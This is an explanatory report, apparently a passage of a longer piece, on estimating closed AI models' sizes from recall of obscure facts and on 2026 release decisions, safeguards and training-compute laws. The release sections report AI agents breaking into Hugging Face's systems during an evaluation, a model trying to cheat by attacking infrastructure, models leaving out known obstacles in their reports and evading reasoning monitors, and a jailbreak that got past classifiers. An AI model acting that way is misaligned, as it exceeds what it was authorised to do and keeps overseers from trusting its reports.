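Newer models match older ones with far fewer parameters on tests of reasoning and programming, so scores on these tests are a poor guide to a model's size. Memory for obscure facts may be an exception. A model can't work out the year a small museum opened, so if it reliably gives the right years for such museums, it must have stored them in its parameters. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate the sizes of closed models. He estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly 10 trillion parameters.

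### Why facts take up parameters

Experiments that Li cites suggest that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking a founding year out of the five centuries since 1500 takes about nine such questions, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or two to five parameters. In general:

parameters ≥ facts stored × bits per fact ÷ bits per parameter

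Li contrasts factual recall with procedural skills such as reasoning or following instructions. One compact method of long division works for every pair of numbers, and developers keep finding better ways to teach small models such methods. But no method can derive a fact like the year a particular bridge opened, so a model has to memorize it.

Applied only to Li's questions, the bound is far too weak to be useful. A model would need only about 6,300 parameters to store all 1,400 answers at 9 bits each. The questions are informative because they sample a larger set of facts. A model that correctly answers half of Li's questions about obscure bridges could presumably answer about half of such questions about all equally obscure bridges. But nobody has counted the facts at each level of obscurity, so Li had to calibrate against open-weight models of known size.

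### The questions and the fitted line

Li sorted his questions into seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. They range from the capital of Norway to the body of water that the Bolshaya Khopa, in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote many of the easy ones, but it couldn't write questions beyond its own knowledge, so for the harder tiers Li drew on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on records of computer scientists. To get full marks on a question about a scientist, a model has to name the person's field and a paper, system, institution or colleague, which makes the answer harder to guess.

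Six landmark models determine the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for instance, if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answers it correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 doesn't. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 defines tier 5, and Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro defines tier 6. Tier 7 holds the questions that no landmark model answered correctly.

In the original version, a right answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A model's accuracy was the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to 89 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

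accuracy = 0.147 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + 0.132

A tenfold increase in parameters adds 14.7 percentage points of accuracy. Much of this slope follows from how Li built the test. A model that knows only the first five tiers scores five-sevenths, so the tier rules nearly fix the landmark models' scores, from about one-seventh at half a billion parameters to five-sevenths at a trillion. A line between those two points rises by 17 points for each tenfold increase. The main evidence that recall tracks size is that models from many other developers fall close to the fitted line, which explains 92% of the variation in accuracy.

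GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%. Subtracting 0.132 from 0.719 and dividing by 0.147 gives 3.99, and 10 to that power is about 9,800, so the line implies about 9,800 billion (9.8 trillion) parameters. Li's unrounded coefficients give 9.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

The estimated size grows exponentially with accuracy, so a change of five percentage points in accuracy changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(0.05 ÷ 0.147), or about 2.2. The estimate for GPT-5.5 would be 4.5 trillion parameters with a score of 66.9% and 21.5 trillion with 76.9%. Because each wrong answer deducted one point, 35 answers changing from right to wrong could lower the score by five percentage points. The estimate is also far outside the range of the data, since the largest model on the line has 1.6 trillion parameters.

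### The audit by Sturgeon and Chan

Two researchers, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan, re-ran Li's code and found that it didn't match his description. Li had written that a tier score could go below zero if a model gave many wrong answers, but his code raised every negative tier score to zero.

This floor mostly helped small models, which tend to give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. A model that gets 10% of a hard tier right and 60% wrong should score −50% on it, but the floor raised that to zero. Removing the floor lowers the small models' scores and makes the line about twice as steep, so a high score implies a much smaller model than it did with the floor.

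Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions with doubtful answers. Many were about researchers who shared a name with someone else, and others were about places or institutions with common names. Together, the two corrections reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. GPT-5.5 had appeared to be 2.4 times the size of GPT-5, but after the corrections it appeared only 10% larger.

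The corrected line fits the open-weight models less well. Removing the floor lowered the share of variation explained from 92% to 82%, so one could defend the floor as the better scoring rule. But most of those models are far smaller than a frontier model, so a good fit among them doesn't show which line is right at several trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 is one of the few available checks near the top of the range. It has about 1 trillion parameters, while the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. Sturgeon and Chan offered their 1.5 trillion estimate for GPT-5.5 as evidence that the method was too sensitive to choices like these, not as a claim to know the model's size.

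### Li's reply and the revised estimates

Li accepted the criticism. He explained that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, and had published them knowing that the work was premature. He then recalculated the estimates under different scoring rules, fitting the line either to all the open-weight models or only to the mixture-of-experts ones. His results for GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters, were:

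| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | All open-weight models | Mixture-of-experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | makes no difference | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Half a point | yes | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Half a point | no | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| One point | yes (original rule) | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| One point | no | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The estimates differ more than fivefold, even though the model's answers are the same in every row. Li chose his original settings because they fitted the open-weight models best. He later conceded that reporting a single number would not be honest, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

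His July 2026 revision drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and keeps 1,311 questions. The new line, fitted to 93 open-weight models, has a slope of 0.159 and an intercept of 0.242. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% under the new rules, which implies 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li puts Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion, GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion, each uncertain by a factor of 3.2 either way. The line gives about 390 billion for GPT-4o, twice Erdil's estimate from price and speed.

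Li presents the method as better at ranking models than at estimating their sizes, but the comparisons between closed models are also unstable. GPT-5.5's estimated size was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.7 in the original version and 1.3 times in the audit. In the revision, it is six to nine times, depending on whether Opus reasons before answering.

Dropping the penalty also rewards guessing. SmolLM2-360M, which has only 362 million parameters, scores 18% on the most obscure tier, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. A model that small can't plausibly know nearly as many of those facts as GPT-5.5, so lucky guesses or lenient marking must explain much of its score.

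On models of known size, the revised method is usually fairly accurate. When Li leaves one model out, fits the line to the rest and predicts the missing size, half of his predictions are within a factor of 1.5 and 86% are within a factor of 3. Some of the errors are very large, though:

| Model | Actual parameters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning on | 1 trillion | 909 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
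| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| GLM-4.7, reasoning on | 358 billion | 1.1 trillion |

The estimates for V4 Pro's two settings differ by a factor of twelve, even though the weights are the same. With reasoning off, V4 Flash is estimated to be eight times the size of V4 Pro, when it is less than a fifth of the size. Li's figures also aren't lower bounds, though the theory might suggest they are, because some of them exceed the model's actual size.

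### Refusals and the choice of training text

A model can refuse to answer a question that it could answer correctly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. On Li's line, the older model's overall score of 72.6% corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters, and the newer model's 51.1% corresponds to 49 billion. It is very unlikely that Anthropic made the new model 22 times smaller. Most of the gap probably comes from training the new model to refuse when it is unsure.

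The results for the later Opus models are harder to interpret. With reasoning off, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 score 73.5%, 67.6% and 61.9%, which would mean 1.3 trillion, 540 billion and 240 billion parameters. Scores on Dai and Fan's counting test, which also follow total parameters, fall sharply in the later Opus releases too. Li also found that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave different wrong answers to all 15 questions that both missed, whereas models that share the same weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question.

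Anthropic therefore probably built Opus 4.7 on a new or heavily altered base model, which could well be smaller. Opus 4.7 has the same list price as Opus 4.6 and 4.8, so the price doesn't indicate such a change. But refusals probably explain part of the fall in its estimated size, because the estimate nearly triples under a heavy penalty for wrong answers, which favours models that decline to guess.

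The text a developer chooses for training also affects recall. Li found that models recognise a researcher more often when the person's name is distinctive or attached to widely used software, and that citations explain only about a third of the differences in recognition. Computer scientists are the subject of 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers. A model trained heavily on computing papers and tutorials may therefore look larger than a model of the same size trained more on medical or legal text.

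In an extreme case, *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained pairs of models of the same size, one on ordinary text and the other on anonymised text, and asked both factual questions without supplying any documents. On one set of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 40.3% correctly after ordinary training and 3.8% after anonymised training. The smallest model trained on ordinary text, with 135 million parameters, answered 12.5% correctly. Judging size by recall would therefore have ranked the 3-billion-parameter model trained on anonymised text as the smaller of these two, although it has 22 times as many parameters.

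No frontier developer is known to train this way. But developers increasingly train on practice problems with checkable answers and on text written by other models, and they may see little reason to teach a model facts such as when minor museums opened. If they leave out more such facts, estimates based on recall will increasingly be too low.

### What survived the audit

Sturgeon and Chan confirmed that recall rises with size among open-weight models, and that for mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicts recall better than active parameter count. In the revised data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in recall, and active parameters 41%. This fits the theory, since different experts can store different facts, even though the model uses only a few experts for each token.

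The advantage of the total count is smaller than those percentages suggest. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for the active count to explain much. When Sturgeon and Chan estimated each count, the typical error was a factor of 1.5 for total parameters and 1.7 for active ones.

The other surviving result is that recall at a given size has hardly improved over time. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li finds a gain of 0.13 points a month, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. If facts followed the Densing Law, the gain would be about 1.3 points a month. Sturgeon and Chan tried to overturn this result in the original data by controlling for developer and model family, removing the landmarks and changing the floor, but it held each time. The interval still allows for some progress. At its upper end, a model would recall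 as much as one 1.8 times its size released a year earlier, while the Densing Law implies it would match one eleven times its size.

### Whether size says more about knowledge than about skill

These results suggest that size is a better signal of how much a model knows than of how well it reasons or works as an agent. Li tested part of this by comparing the sizes of open-weight models with their published scores on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

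| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | 0.1 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.0 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 52% | 2.0 points |

The order is what the inference predicts, but the percentages overstate the case. Li built his questions using models of known size, so they were bound to predict size well. SimpleQA is a more independent test, but the ten models tested on it happen to follow the size trend unusually closely. Li's questions explain 99% of the variation among those ten, compared with about 90% among the models tested on the other three benchmarks.

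The monthly gains are better evidence. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 24 points a year, while scores on SimpleQA barely changed. A buyer who knows only that a model has 30 billion parameters can make a reasonable guess at its factual recall, but needs the release date to guess its science score.

Distillation also affects the two abilities differently. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model learned R1's way of working through problems but gained almost none of its extra knowledge. It scores 57.2% on Li's questions, almost the same as Llama 3.3 70B's 56.8% and well below R1's 70.3%.

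Researchers can't test the effect of size directly on closed models, but these models' scores show how far knowledge and skill can diverge. GPT-4.1 scores 77.2% on Li's questions and o3-mini only 52.7%, yet o3-mini is far better at competition mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro scores lower than GPT-5 on Li's questions, 68.8% against 75.8%, but 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 Pro, which once led that index, is less than a point ahead of the ordinary GPT-5.5 in recall, so its advantage is mostly in using the same knowledge better.

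There is less evidence on agents, because none of the benchmarks in Li's comparison involves long tasks. Opus 4.7 kept up with Anthropic's rising trend in general capability while its recall fell, which supports the inference. Alazraki and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models suggest the opposite, since the larger model did much better on the longest tasks.

Those Qwen3 models, however, came from one developer and one generation. When training is similar, a larger model is likely to be more knowledgeable and a better agent. When models come from different developers or dates, larger size is still a fair sign of broader knowledge, but differences in training can easily matter more than size for reasoning and agent work. Even the knowledge advantage matters less to a buyer whose agent can search the web for facts like the bridge's opening year.

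## Release decisions in 2026, and the parts played by cost and danger

Outsiders have to guess at a model's size and serving cost, but its developer knows both, as well as how the model behaved in tests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to withhold some of their strongest models from most customers. Restricted access would be another sign of size if the models were withheld because they were too expensive to serve, but if the reason was what they could do, a cheap model might need restricting as much as an expensive one.

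### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic announced no plans for a commercial release, but it published a model card, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially.

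Anthropic's stated reason was security. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers' models to have the same ability soon. Willison (2026) summarised the argument that day as a need to give the software industry time to prepare.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. In the leaked draft, Anthropic made a general release depend on greater efficiency, a condition that would have applied to a harmless model too. The Information adds that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products had become less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. Glasswing added little to the load, since the $100 million of credits Anthropic committed equals about two days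 of sales at that rate.

Anthropic also had no equal competitor at the time, so waiting probably cost it few customers.

A chip shortage better explains why Anthropic delayed wider access to Mythos Preview than why it chose the organisations that got early access. When OpenAI ran out of GPUs for GPT-4.5, it charged a very high price and released the model first to the subscribers who paid most. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview the same way, since the model already cost five times as much as Opus. Instead, it chose organisations that maintain or defend important software and paid for much of their use. Before June, it added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

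In June, Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale with new safeguards and a price 60% lower. Because this removed both obstacles at once, the release date doesn't show whether cost or danger had caused the delay. Either one would probably have been enough to delay a general release in April, but only security explains who got access in the meantime.

### One model at one price, with two levels of access

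The June release separates danger from cost more clearly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model and cost $10/$50. Serving a token takes about as much computing for a Glasswing partner as for anyone else, so serving cost can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.

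The difference is the classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation by a rival, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. More than 95% of early sessions had no such switch, and in those Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove only the biology classifiers.

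Anthropic released Fable because it had come to trust these classifiers, based on good but incomplete evidence. It paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

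Cost still affected access. Developers could use Fable through the API without special limits, but Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks, until the company had more chip capacity. The classifiers restricted what all users could do with the model.

Anthropic later changed the safeguards without changing the base price. Axios reports that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, intervened 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Developers had complained that harmless requests were being blocked, so customer pressure probably contributed, along with better classifiers.

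### The export controls of June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

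According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order because it learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but causes more false alarms in ordinary coding.

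On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, although that also comes from Anthropic. If the tests of weaker models are right, the order suspended Anthropic's two most capable models while at least eight others that could do the same thing stayed on sale. One of them was Chinese, so an American export order couldn't have stopped its spread.

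The order was defensible, because a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and on 12 June nobody could be sure that the technique would only unlock routine work. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure, but establishing that took more than two weeks of testing.

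### What OpenAI's danger ratings followed

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It made the model generally available on 9 July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, despite their very different prices. High and Critical are levels in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a model needs. The table compares the ratings and launch prices of five OpenAI models. Self-improvement here means the ability to do AI research and development.

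| Model | Input/output | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | High | below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | High | below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | Critical | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | Critical | High |

Anyone who used OpenAI's prices to decide which models needed cyber safeguards would have made serious mistakes. In July the most expensive of these models was rated High for cybersecurity, and by November customers could buy a model rated Critical for a third of that model's output price. The levels are broad, though, so two models with the same rating can differ a good deal, and within the GPT-6.2 pair the more expensive model does have the higher self-improvement rating.

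### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company reached the first Critical rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Astra's tokens cost more than Sol's, but an attacker could well have paid less per working exploit.

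Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI released the model anyway, two days after announcing the rating, but withheld its strongest cyber functions from the public version, which refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers got those functions first, with wider access for defenders planned through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests with known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards still had to catch the remaining 8.5%.

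The models' behaviour mattered as well as their ability. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of very hard or impossible tasks, with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI considered Astra its most aligned model, meaning the most likely to stay within what its developers and users had authorised. That made it easier to justify releasing a model with more dangerous skills.

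### Two updates to Astra, one of them shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price.

The history of the Astra line, unlike this pair of decisions alone, rules out the simpler explanation that OpenAI holds back its biggest model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had no general objection to selling models of that tier. GPT-6.1 Astra, the version it shelved, behaved differently. Size alone would also be an odd reason to withhold it while selling a Sol that Woolf, in his own use, found comparable to GPT-6 Astra.

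GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI sold with a High rating for self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which gives Astra this rating and finds that Sol fell short of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. Despite the higher rating, OpenAI sold Astra through the API and several paid ChatGPT plans rather than only to vetted users, though with closer monitoring.

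Some of the test results for GPT-6.2 were not reassuring. Astra and Sol both had an increased tendency to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file or a search tool that didn't work. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that this showed up in two tests and that OpenAI planned to keep investigating after the release. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted what they refuse. In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

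Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting these problems plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough if they were needed. Tests informed OpenAI's decisions, but the company still had to judge which failures were acceptable. It also had a strong commercial reason to release, as Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Outsiders can't test GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't check whether it behaved much worse than the version OpenAI sold seven weeks later.

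### Why the most expensive product is the wrong place to stop

By autumn Anthropic was applying its strictest cyber arrangements beyond the Mythos line. It extended its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for access to advanced cyber functions, to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and future models.

Anthropic's published scores show why. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. It costs $4/$20, compared with $10/$50 for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. All the models below ran without the safeguards that would have blocked these tasks.

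| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Anthropic ran these tests itself, and gaps of three points might disappear if the tests were repeated. Even so, a model at 40% of the price was at least about as capable as the one Anthropic had reserved for vetted organisations. A safeguard that applied only to the most expensive product would not have covered the cheaper model, which had the better scores for seven weeks until the Mythos line moved ahead again in November.

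Anthropic's data retention rule is tied more directly to capability. Since June, Anthropic has required customers to let it keep traffic for 30 days on Mythos-class models and on future models of similar or higher capability, regardless of price, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests.

### The case for size and cost as early warnings

Size and cost can still help developers decide what to test. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Someone has to test a model to learn whether it meets that description. Expert attacks on a hardened browser take skilled people and time, so a developer can't run the full set on every checkpoint of every model and needs an easier way to choose which ones to test.

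Before training begins, when there is no model to test, a developer already knows how many parameters the model will have and roughly how much compute it will use. If the planned run is much larger than any before it, the developer has good reason to schedule testers. Mythos Preview, which was larger than Opus and well above the company's trend, fits this pattern.

False alarms are tolerable if they only lead to a test. GPT-4.5 would have set off any alarm based on size, and testers would have spent some weeks finding no significant increase in risk. Using the same alarm to ban or restrict models would have been much harder to defend.

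Missed warnings are the more serious problem. An alarm based on total compute would probably not have gone off for o1, whose reasoning training seems to have added very little compute, and one based on price would have missed GPT-6.2 Sol. Developers should also start full tests after a major round of reinforcement learning, after distilling a restricted model into a cheaper one, or when a model outscores the last fully tested one on a quick internal benchmark. These checks require few resources and cover the main ways small models have caught up.

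Price is the least useful of these warnings because outsiders usually learn it on the day of release, when the developer should already have finished testing.

### Models in use before their release

A developer can have a capability before announcing it. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reports that Anthropic had already been using Mythos Preview to find serious flaws for weeks when it announced the model. A buyer looking at the models on sale in March would have underestimated what Anthropic could do at the time.

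The gap was also visible with Astra. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model, about four weeks before any customer could use it. Even before release, a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could take harmful actions without being asked, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during an evaluation. OpenAI therefore applies its protections against unauthorised actions during development as well as after release.

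A company's safety promises can also depend on when it considers a model deployed. Anthropic's scaling policy requires it to publish a risk discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company did not do this on time. Anthropic treats the model as publicly deployed by 7 April, the day it was announced. A rule that applied from first internal use would leave less room for this dispute and would cover the weeks when only the developer has the model.

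OpenAI similarly described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had deployed externally with a High rating for self-improvement, so its staff may have used an earlier one internally. Public release matters least for this risk, because a developer can use a model to speed up its own research without selling it to anyone. On 28 August, six days before customers got GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI restarted a large training run for later versions.

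## Training-compute thresholds in law

A large training run can create legal duties before the model is finished. The European Union and three American states each set an amount of training compute above which a developer must report on a model's risks. These thresholds are the most formal use of size as a proxy for capability, and the laws differ most in what happens when size is a poor guide to what a model can do.

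### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but kept this threshold, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, with text as of 27 July 2026.

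A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, because later training counts too.

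The developer can argue that its model is an exception and is not among the most advanced. The developer must prove this, and should supply benchmark results or forecasts. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards do not help the developer's case, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

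GPT-4.5 would have been a difficult test case. OpenAI could have cited o1's higher ECI score, but it would also have had to account for GPT-4.5's training compute, which was roughly 30 times the threshold. The Act doesn't specify how far behind the leading model a model must be.

### Three American laws with one line

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Because compute defines the category, a developer can't argue that a foundation model above the threshold falls outside it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois adopted the same figure in SB 315.

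| Law | Line (FLOP) | Takes effect | Revenue test for the fullest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, rebuttable | August 2025, full enforcement a year later | none |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2026 | $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | $500 million a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | $500 million a year |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they were probably below the American threshold, though many were above the European one. GPT-4.5 was above both, even on the low estimate of its training compute. If the state laws had been in force, they would have covered GPT-4.5 but probably not o3, even though its Pro version scored almost 10 points higher than GPT-4.5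 on the ECI.

### What falls due before release

None of these laws requires official approval before a model is released. The EU's duties start earliest, because the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run. Once a model falls into the systemic-risk class, its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also have the required documentation ready when it puts the model on the market.

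In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report before or at deployment on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers that, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish and follow a safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

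California counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to fix their own software, so its limited release to them probably counts as deployment if the model exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Purely internal use doesn't count, but large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of its risks. These summaries are due every three months by default, so one could easily arrive after a model has gone on sale.

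New York's duties are similar, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but need not describe the model. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

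Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states requires. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill in July 2026, says the audit and transparency reporting duties start on 1 January 2028.

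### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the best-known case for basing legal thresholds on training compute. Compute is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, from the chips it has reserved. They recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and using other evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs.

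Compute thresholds exempt most small developers from paperwork. At $2 per H100-hour, with chips running at half their peak speed, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million and 10²⁶ about $110 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

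California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria but rather poorly on outside verification. For example, outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute range from 7 to 34 times GPT-4's. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, points out that Alibaba didn't disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so a company that fine-tunes the model may not know whether the total compute exceeds the threshold.

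### Why the link to risk is loose

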